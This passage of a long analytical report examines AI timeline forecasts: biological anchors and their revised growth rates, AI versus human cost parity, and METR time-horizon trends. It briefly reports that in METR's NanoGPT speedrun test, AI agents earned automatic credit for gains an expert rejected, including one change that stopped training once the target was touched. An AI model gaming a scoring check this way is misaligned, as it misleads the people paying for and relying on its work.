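Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* by defending a more modest use of the model. He granted that AI almost certainly won't come from one huge training run of the kind Cotra described, and that computing is probably not the only obstacle. He valued the model because it describes one expensive route that might well work. By the time developers can afford that route, they will probably have either taken it or found a cheaper one.

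On this view, new methods strengthen the argument. If they arrive, AI comes before the date when brute force would have been enough, and that date was only meant as a soft upper bound. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Karnofsky, quotes Cotra making the same point. Yudkowsky's main answer was that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not far from GPT-3's design was a strong contender, given decades to refine it.

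Cotra thought there were good reasons to call her result an upper bound, but she then adjusted for everything that might cause delay and settled on "a rough central estimate". Anyone who quoted 2050 as the likely date was therefore reading her correctly.

Karnofsky's own probabilities were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He also had trouble seeing how anyone could reasonably put the chance by 2036 above 50%. This limit on how early AI might come needs different support from a limit on how late. The argument that developers will take the expensive route or a cheaper one shows only that AI shouldn't come much later than the crossing. To say that AI is unlikely before 2036, Karnofsky needed the growth rates to be about right and cheaper methods to be slow in coming.

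### What happened to the growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs Cotra and Davidson used with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with projections of what AI companies planned to do next. Alexander reports the comparison in Astral Codex Ten. Each number below is a yearly growth factor.

| Quantity | Forecast | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing in the largest training runs | About 2.8 (implied) | 3.6 |
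| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Alexander's account gives 3.6 as both the yearly growth factor that the forecasters expected for effective compute and the one that Epoch AI found for physical computing. Both figures can be right, since the expected 3.6 includes algorithms improving by 30% a year, which leaves about 2.8 for physical computing, a little below the actual rate. But no single factor describes Cotra's forecast well. In the simplified version above, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year until 2025, then 2.5-fold a year until spending nears its limit. Its growth from 2020 to 2035 averages about 3.5-fold a year.

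Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing well, and so more or less foresaw the wave of data-centre construction. They left out a smaller factor, the increasing length of training runs. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add.

The consequence for the date is easy to work out. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander puts the distance from there to human-level AI at twelve orders of magnitude. The crossing formula gives

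- at 3.6-fold a year, 27.6 / 1.28, or about 22 years
- at 10.7-fold a year, 27.6 / 2.37, or about 12 years

Starting in 2020, the threshold is crossed in about 2042 at the slower growth rate and about 2032 at the faster one. The first date is close to Davidson's median of 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's full model, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, the result was 2030.

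This median of 2030 was far outside what Cotra had presented as likely. In her model, the training run had about an 8% chance of being affordable before 2030, and the earliest median she considered plausible was 2040. A 2030 median also conflicts with Karnofsky's early limit, because it implies a chance above 50% by 2036. In 2022 Epoch AI had still been more worried that forecasts like Cotra's were too early. It had found that a widely cited estimate of growth in training compute was too high, so it advised caution about those forecasts.

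### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra took her rate mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computing it took to train a network to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 a newer network needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She also drew on Christiano's reading of an older study by Grace, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months across six fields.

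She then chose a slower rate than the one for image classifiers. Researchers can aim directly at a fixed, simple task and measure their progress on it, but they can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

The adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. It accounts for only about a third of the error, and even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, is well below 3.0. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so most of the available savings had already been made, while frontier AI still had much more room to improve.

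The next table combines each estimate of algorithmic progress with the actual growth in physical computing, 3.6-fold a year.

| Source of the estimate | Halving time | Yearly gain | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's choice | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 | 17 to 18 |
| Grace's six fields, as Christiano read them | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 | 14 to 18 |
| Image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7 | 15 |
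| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's comparison | About 8 months | 3.0 | 12 |

Differences over algorithms alone therefore move the crossing by about six years. A buyer can check how many operations a dollar buys, but estimates of algorithmic progress are less reliable because they depend on which old method, new method and task a researcher compares. The rate for frontier language models was the best available guide in 2025, but algorithms may bring a transformative model closer at a different rate, which was Cotra's original worry.

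The error also weakens a common reason for building forecasts on hardware. In its 2022 summary, Epoch AI defended Cotra's focus on computing partly by noting that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012, a figure from the AlexNet study. With hardware gaining 3.6-fold a year and algorithms 3.0-fold, the two contribute almost equally to growth in effective compute.

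### Did the anchors do their job?

Alexander judges Cotra's forecast generously in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that Cotra chose the right quantity, that progress since 2020 has come from more effective compute, and that correcting the growth rates is enough to produce a sensible date. He argues that the odd anchors did no harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates. He admits that this may have been luck.

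It's hard to give the anchors much credit for this, because the cancellation reflects how Cotra spread her weights and isn't evidence that the middle of the range is right. Someone who guesses a stranger's age by averaging 5, 40 and 75 gets 40 with or without the extremes, but has learned nothing about the stranger. Likewise, an estimate made up almost entirely of computation by nematodes doesn't become informative because another estimate sits equally far below the middle. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, but these anchors are rival theories of what AI requires, and at most one of them can describe the route that needs the least computing.

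A corrected date of 2030 does not confirm the anchors either. Alexander favours the date because it "matches the current vibes", and he finds that the anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go. Both judgements rely on people's impressions in 2026, which could be wrong. Some of the people who hold those impressions had also been using Cotra's framework for years.

Alexander offers one piece of outside evidence. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, had found that models could do work that takes people hours, and he concludes that this rules out horizons of seconds. But METR measures the length of the task, while Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. A model that learned mostly from one-second examples might still manage work that takes hours, and if so, the short-horizon anchor would look more plausible.

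People also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. Around 2024, developers began to have models compute for much longer before answering, and the length of task that models could complete started to grow faster. Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, since progress stayed smooth and the effect is small next to twelve orders of magnitude. But it did let models do more with the same training run. Even a modest change of this kind means that a fixed number of training operations no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability, and a threshold in training compute depends on that relation.

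### A tested trend and an untested line

The years since 2020 are a fair test of Cotra's growth rates but hardly a test of the threshold. Her forecasts for price and spending did well, and her forecast for algorithms failed. Crox's forecast of 2030 keeps the old computing requirements and changes only how fast developers approach them, so it is exactly as trustworthy as the anchors were in 2020.

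Faster growth does make errors in the threshold less costly. The dates below start from 10²³ operations in 2020 and assume constant growth.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Crossing at 3.6-fold a year | Crossing at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |
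| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, and AI has not yet had an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. This counts against the anchor, but only slightly against Cotra, who gave it a weight of 5%. The years from about 2029 to 2031 should be more informative, because training runs would then reach three anchors with a combined weight of 60%. If they pass all three and no transformative AI follows, the threshold was probably too low, or computing was not what mattered most. If transformative AI arrives well before then, the threshold was too high. An arrival close to 2030 would be encouraging, but it would not show which of the three anchors was right, or whether any of them was.

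The later dates in the table are less likely to hold, because the computing they require may cost more than anyone would spend. If physical computing grows 3.6-fold a year and a dollar buys 49% more of it each year, as Epoch AI estimated for recent chips, then the cost of the largest training run grows about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from $1 million in 2020, that cost would reach about $40 billion in 2032. In 2037, when the largest run would reach the evolution anchor, it would be about $5 trillion, more than ten times the limit Cotra set on spending.

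## When AI work costs less than human work

Once a developer has trained a model, its users pay only for the work it does. Some threshold arguments therefore predict that AI will start to replace people at cost parity, the point at which a finished piece of work costs the same from an AI system as from a person. This threshold is easier to set than one based on the brain because anyone can look up a wage, but it is difficult to find out what AI work costs.

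### Three prices

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may be talking about any of three prices.

- *A unit of computing.* This is the price of an operation on a chip. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on the newer chip buys about 37 times as much computing.
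- *A token.* Tokens are the short pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Developers charge for each one. The models compared in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) had list prices of $0.40 to $50 per million tokens written.
- *A finished piece of work.* This depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens the model uses, and how often it fails.

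A human wage can be compared only with the price of an AI's finished work. A model with cheap tokens may still be expensive to use if it needs millions of them or if most of its work is wrong.

*Same Context, Different Agents* reports what it cost to run AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) on data tasks. One run cost $8.46 on average with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with the model GLM. Splitting the task among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models, although the price per token stayed the same.

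Even for a single model, the price of a task is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines coding agents, whose token use varies widely between problems and between runs. Most of the tokens are input, because the agents repeatedly feed the same material back into the model. Runs that use more tokens don't succeed more often.

### The break-even rule

AI work is cheaper than human work when

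(price per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate < wage × hours

Dividing by the success rate accounts for the failed attempts, which an employer also pays for. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and someone has to check each one.

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $20, checking it takes $30 of a person's time, and half of all attempts succeed. Each success then costs $50 / 0.5, or $100. A person who earns $150 an hour and needs two hours for the same task costs $300, so the AI is cheaper by two thirds.

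This assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose one failure in five gets through. Out of ten attempts, five succeed, the checker rejects four, and one is bad work that the employer accepts. Six attempts in ten now end the job, so the average cost *falls*, to about $83. The AI looks cheaper because the employer has started to accept bad work. One accepted piece in six is wrong, and if each mistake costs $1,300 to put right, the true average is $300 and the saving is gone. (People make mistakes as well. If one in twenty of the person's pieces had the same flaw, the AI would stay cheaper until a mistake cost about $1,860.)

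Checking also limits how much a cheaper model can save. If the model in the example were free, finished work would still cost $60. If it succeeded only one time in ten, finished work would cost $500, and making the model free would lower that only to $300, the same as paying the person.

The rule assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason. A cautious employer might allow one attempt and give the job to a person if it fails. That costs $50 plus half of $300, or $200 on average, so it saves half as much as the rule implies.

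The cost comparison becomes less favorable to AI as tasks get longer. In the next table, attempts and checks cost the same per hour of work as before, and the success rate halves with every two hours added to the task.

| Length of task for a person | Success rate | Cost from AI | Cost from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $100 | $300 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $400 | $600 |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | $1,200 | $900 |
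| 8 hours | 6.25% | $3,200 | $1,200 |

The AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about 5.2 hours. Halving the price of attempts and checks would extend that to 7.2 hours. Doubling the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, from two hours to four, would extend it to 10.3 hours. Reliability therefore matters more than price in this example, although an employer who could split a long job into two-hour parts and check each one would avoid much of the drop in reliability on long tasks.

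AI doesn't reach cost parity with people on a single date, because the same model can cost far less than a person for short tasks and far more for long ones.

### Are agents getting more expensive?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI work. He divided the cost of attempting a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need to complete it. He read the costs from a METR chart that shows how much each model's time horizon rises with spending per task.

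A human engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour, however long the task. The models' curves climb steeply and then flatten, so each model has a spending level at which its work is cheapest. At that level, xAI's Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 costs $40. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve finally flattens, o3 costs $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, and GPT-5's cost rises from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks.

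These prices are for attempts, and half of the attempts fail. By the break-even rule, an hour of successful work costs twice as much, which is $700 for o3, excluding the cost of checking the work.

Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and near their limits. He concluded that some of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that can't keep rising, and that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind the trend. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older one, so the estimates may be several times too high. If o3's real price were a third of the estimate, an attempt at its limit would cost about as much per hour as the engineer.

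Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead in a 2026 post that the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen, and that time horizons keep growing even under tight spending caps.

Both readings can be correct because they concern different parts of the same curves. METR wants to measure the most a model can do, so it lets spending on the model continue until the results stop improving. In the last part of the curve, a lot of money buys very little improvement, and hourly costs there can rise even while the rest of the curve gets better. Here is an invented example with an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

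| | Longest task at a tenth of the engineer's cost | Longest task at any cost | Hourly cost of the longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | $120 |
| Newer model | 4 hours | 6 hours | $240 |

The hourly cost doubles in the last column. But with spending capped at a tenth of the engineer's cost, the time horizon grows fourfold at $12 an hour. The newer model's four-hour task costs four times as much as the older model's one-hour task, but the engineer's cost also rises fourfold between those tasks.

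Forecasters mainly need to know whether the affordable time horizon falls steadily further behind the headline one. In the example it doesn't, because it is two thirds of the headline figure for both models. If time horizons doubled every six months, practical use would lag by a constant three and a half months or so. Redwood's result favours a constant lag, and Ord's data are too limited to rule it out.

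Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a separate objection, that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release. The cost of a given level of ability then falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell threefold over those eight months.

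At those rates, o3's $700 for an hour of successful work would fall to the engineer's $120 in nine to thirteen months, so high cost would delay the use of new abilities by about a year. But the rates come largely from benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well. Epoch AI acknowledges that such models are more brittle in general use.

### How fast is AI work getting cheaper?

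Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling each year range from a few per cent to a factor of several hundred. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different prices.

The largest declines are in the price of tokens. Epoch AI found that the lowest price per token among models that reached a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. This doesn't account for the number of tokens used, which has grown as models have learned to reason at length before they answer.

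Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs instead. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value, while the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times more. On one science test, about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending. On mathematics and programming tests, the share was much smaller.

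Programming is the closest of these tests to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points, and their 90% confidence interval runs from a rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall.

A newer study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI puts the fall in cost at 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and games. Pplware, a Portuguese technology site, says in its account of the study, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, that o3 could answer doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 each in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its accuracy for $0.0004 each, more than 700 times less. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by only 32%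 a quarter. One possible reason, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much slower fall. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of a token from a model of constant ability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall came from new models that were better than older ones but cost about the same. Half of the fall happened in two months of 2025, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

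Zhu's figure also depends on which tests define ability. Leaving out six tests that models may have seen in training barely changes how the models rank, but it slows the estimated fall to about 30% a year. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and can't show whether tasks took more or fewer tokens before that. The data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price of a task.

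| What the series prices | Fall in price each year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same model (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 33 years |
| Tokens at constant ability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Test runs at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 1 to 1.4 years |
| Test questions at a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | 13-fold | 11 months |

The last two rows track the cheapest model at each moment, as if buyers switched whenever something better appeared. Few real buyers switch that often. Zhu tracks the whole market. The cheapest model is the right one to track when forecasting what AI *could* cost, and Gundlach and colleagues roughly agree with Emberson and Roodman on that question.

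None of these series includes the cost of checking, because test answers can be marked automatically. In the break-even example, a 13-fold fall would cut the price of an attempt from $20 to about $1.50 and the cost of finished work from $100 to $63. A 40% fall in the price of an attempt would cut the cost of finished work to $84. After a year, the employer's bill would differ by only $21 between the two rates, unless the model also became more reliable or easier to check.

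### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR (2026) directly measured cost parity for one kind of work, improving a piece of software by trial and error. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

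METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading contestants said that six of their improvements, which increased speed by 9.8% in total, had taken around 140 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours spent on every improvement, based on the code and discussion. METR raised these estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six improvements it could check. Both methods gave roughly 14 to 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

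Six AI models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each. METR reran their solutions many times, because training time varies by chance and a lucky run can look like an improvement. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

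These numbers depend heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR calls highly uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon about 27 times longer and changes which model ranks first. The agents make a little progress cheaply and then slow down, so a small change in the price of human work can greatly shift the point where AI and human costs are equal.

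The scoring program also accepted some progress that an expert would not. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adopting. He rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the model touched the target. An employer who relied on the automatic score would have paid for the rejected work and counted it as a success.

The results may be unfair to the agents in other ways. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. The share was probably this high because the agents always had 32 chips available and used them wastefully. The record they started from already included some improvements by AI, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models, including Opus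 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Still, $3,300 is small next to the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest. Running an agent twice also doesn't double the gain. METR suspects that each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that further spending adds very little once it has found them.

An expenditure horizon exists only because agents' progress slows sooner than people's as spending rises, so the method would stop working for an agent that kept up at every budget. METR notes that if agents kept up in this way across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions. Unlike most thresholds in this report, this one measures the work itself, so it depends much less on a sufficiency premise. But METR has only one set of runs on one problem, which is too little data to extrapolate a trend.

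### Wages that follow the price of computing

The break-even rule treats the wage as fixed. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how wages would change in a world with human-level AI. Restrepo assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work. As computing becomes more plentiful, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on, though people may still do some less essential work. Wages then converge to the value of the computing needed to replace a worker.

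If $5 worth of computing can do what a person does in an hour, competition from AI gives employers little reason to pay a person more than $5 for that hour. The computing should be valued at what it could earn elsewhere, so wages could stay high if computing were scarce and in high demand. The hourly prices given earlier for a brain's worth of computing would be a rough guide to wages only if the right software existed and the chips had no better use.

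In the model, labour's share of income also shrinks towards zero, and this can happen without wages falling. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing. If the economy has 100 units of computing, people earn half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%, even if each person earns as much as before.

Restrepo's model does not predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it starts by assuming human-level AI. Under that assumption, we can use the falling price of computing to work out where wages would go, but not whether human-level AI is near.

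In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) highlight Restrepo's finding that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing limits the use of AI, and abruptly if the limit is what AI can do. In the first case, computing prices would give some warning. In the second, computing might be cheap for years with little effect on wages, until a new model could suddenly do the work.

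### From cost parity to adoption

An AI system that is cheaper than a person in a test may not be cheaper at work. METR's time horizons compare models with people who are new to a project, such as a recent hire or an outside contractor. An experienced employee is often much faster. If a task takes a newcomer two hours but takes a colleague who knows the code 40 minutes, the colleague costs $100 at $150 an hour, the same as the AI in the break-even example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically, and that agents do worse on such messy work.

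The break-even rule also omits the cost of setting up a system. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) examined this cost for computer vision, software that interprets images. It estimated that, at the prices of the time, American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate visual tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages they paid for such tasks. In one example, a bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by having a camera check the ingredients, far less than the system would cost. A large company could spread the cost over many more workers.

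Language models should spread more easily because one model can do many jobs and a small firm can rent it by the token, so the 23% figure is a poor forecast for them. But a firm still has to connect the model to its own records, decide who checks the work, and reorganise jobs around it. A bakery has fewer hours of work than a larger firm over which to recover that expense.

Firms can also start adopting AI before it is as cheap as a human for a whole job. An engineer can give AI the short tasks it does more cheaply and keep the long ones. METR expects people who choose well in this way to outperform both people and agents working alone. But people don't always choose well, and METR notes that some experiments have found people doing worse with AI than without it. When engineers do choose well, their firm may spend heavily on AI even though AI would still cost more than an engineer for much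 of the job.

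## Test scores and task lengths as thresholds

Moravec and Cotra both had to guess how much computing would produce a given level of ability. A forecaster can avoid that guess by measuring ability directly, plotting AI systems' scores on a test and estimating when the scores will reach human level. But tests differ from jobs, so the argument needs a different sufficiency premise, that a system with a human-level score can do human work.

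This premise has failed before. According to Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models outscored people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Models also soon master each test, and their scores on it aren't comparable with their scores on the harder test that replaces it, so no trend line lasts long enough to extrapolate. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a person needs to do them.

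### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works in three steps.

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and this average is the task's length. The shortest tasks take a few seconds and the longest about a day.
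2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the chance is 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The first two figures are close to those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

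A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

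| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The latest change came on 20 November 2026, with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for that figure and for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

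### From a time horizon to a date

To get a date for advanced AI, a forecaster has to choose a task length that would matter, often a month or a year of work. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a work-month takes 3.4 doublings, and reaching a work-year takes another 3.6.

| Doubling time | 16 hours to a work-month | 16 hours to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
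| 89 days | 300 days | 620 days |
| 131 days | 440 days | 910 days |
| 207 days | 700 days | 1,440 days |

The two faster rates come from METR (2026), which in January estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 131 days for the trend since 2023. The slowest is close to METR's first estimate, seven months for the period since 2019. At these rates, starting from spring 2026, the horizon would reach a month in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on how much of the past the forecaster thinks is relevant.

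The 16-hour starting point is only illustrative. METR gave it as a lower bound and considered measurements above it unreliable with the tasks it had. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling, or three to seven months. If the horizon is instead a 40-hour week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-month in mid-2027 and a work-year in mid-2028.

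All of these dates assume exponential growth. METR tested this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. It rejected a curve that levels off because the data showed no sign of slowing. The exponential describes the past well, but it doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first.

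Forecasts based on task length often don't examine which length matters. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that horizons are growing tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of three years to human-level AI, although its author expects the growth to slow. The best models then had horizons of about five hours. Three years of growth at that rate would bring them to 5,000 hours, or two and a half work-years, and slower growth would leave them lower. The trend doesn't establish whether a system that completes such tasks half the time counts as human-level AI.

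### Kokotajlo's changing requirement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses an explicit threshold to forecast the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would require an 80% time horizon of three years.

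In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the requirement to one year, citing the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the lower requirement was one of four causes. The group had also adopted METR's revised tasks and added three new models to its data, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

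A simple calculation shows how much each change can matter. Suppose that the 80% horizon starts at four hours and grows exponentially.

| Requirement | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years | 5.5 months | 58 months |
| 3 work-years | 4 months | 42 months |
| 1 work-year | 4 months | 36 months |

The faster doubling saves 16 months and the lower requirement saves six. Cutting a threshold to a third removes only 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo's actual model is more complicated and works through effective compute, so only the proportions are informative.

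Kokotajlo may well have been right to lower the threshold, since watching a model do useful work teaches something about how much a model with a given horizon can do. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models in the data, and their long horizons were part of the case for a faster doubling time. Opus 4.6 therefore contributed to the lower threshold, the longer measured horizons and the faster doubling time, each of which made the forecast date earlier. A reader who thinks METR overrated the model has reason to discount all three.

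By August the group had lost confidence in the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next doubling makes them twice as fast and the one after that three times as fast. Uplift is closer to actual software engineering than a test is, but someone still has to decide how large an uplift amounts to an automated coder.

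The largest recent change in the group's forecasts had nothing to do with task lengths. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

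Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying competitors could use it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

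The group's record gives some reason for caution about 2027. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. The November update, however, has the speed-up from AI running five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true, since the pace figures cover a range of measures, while the November figure is a single estimate for one company.

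### How precise is a long horizon?

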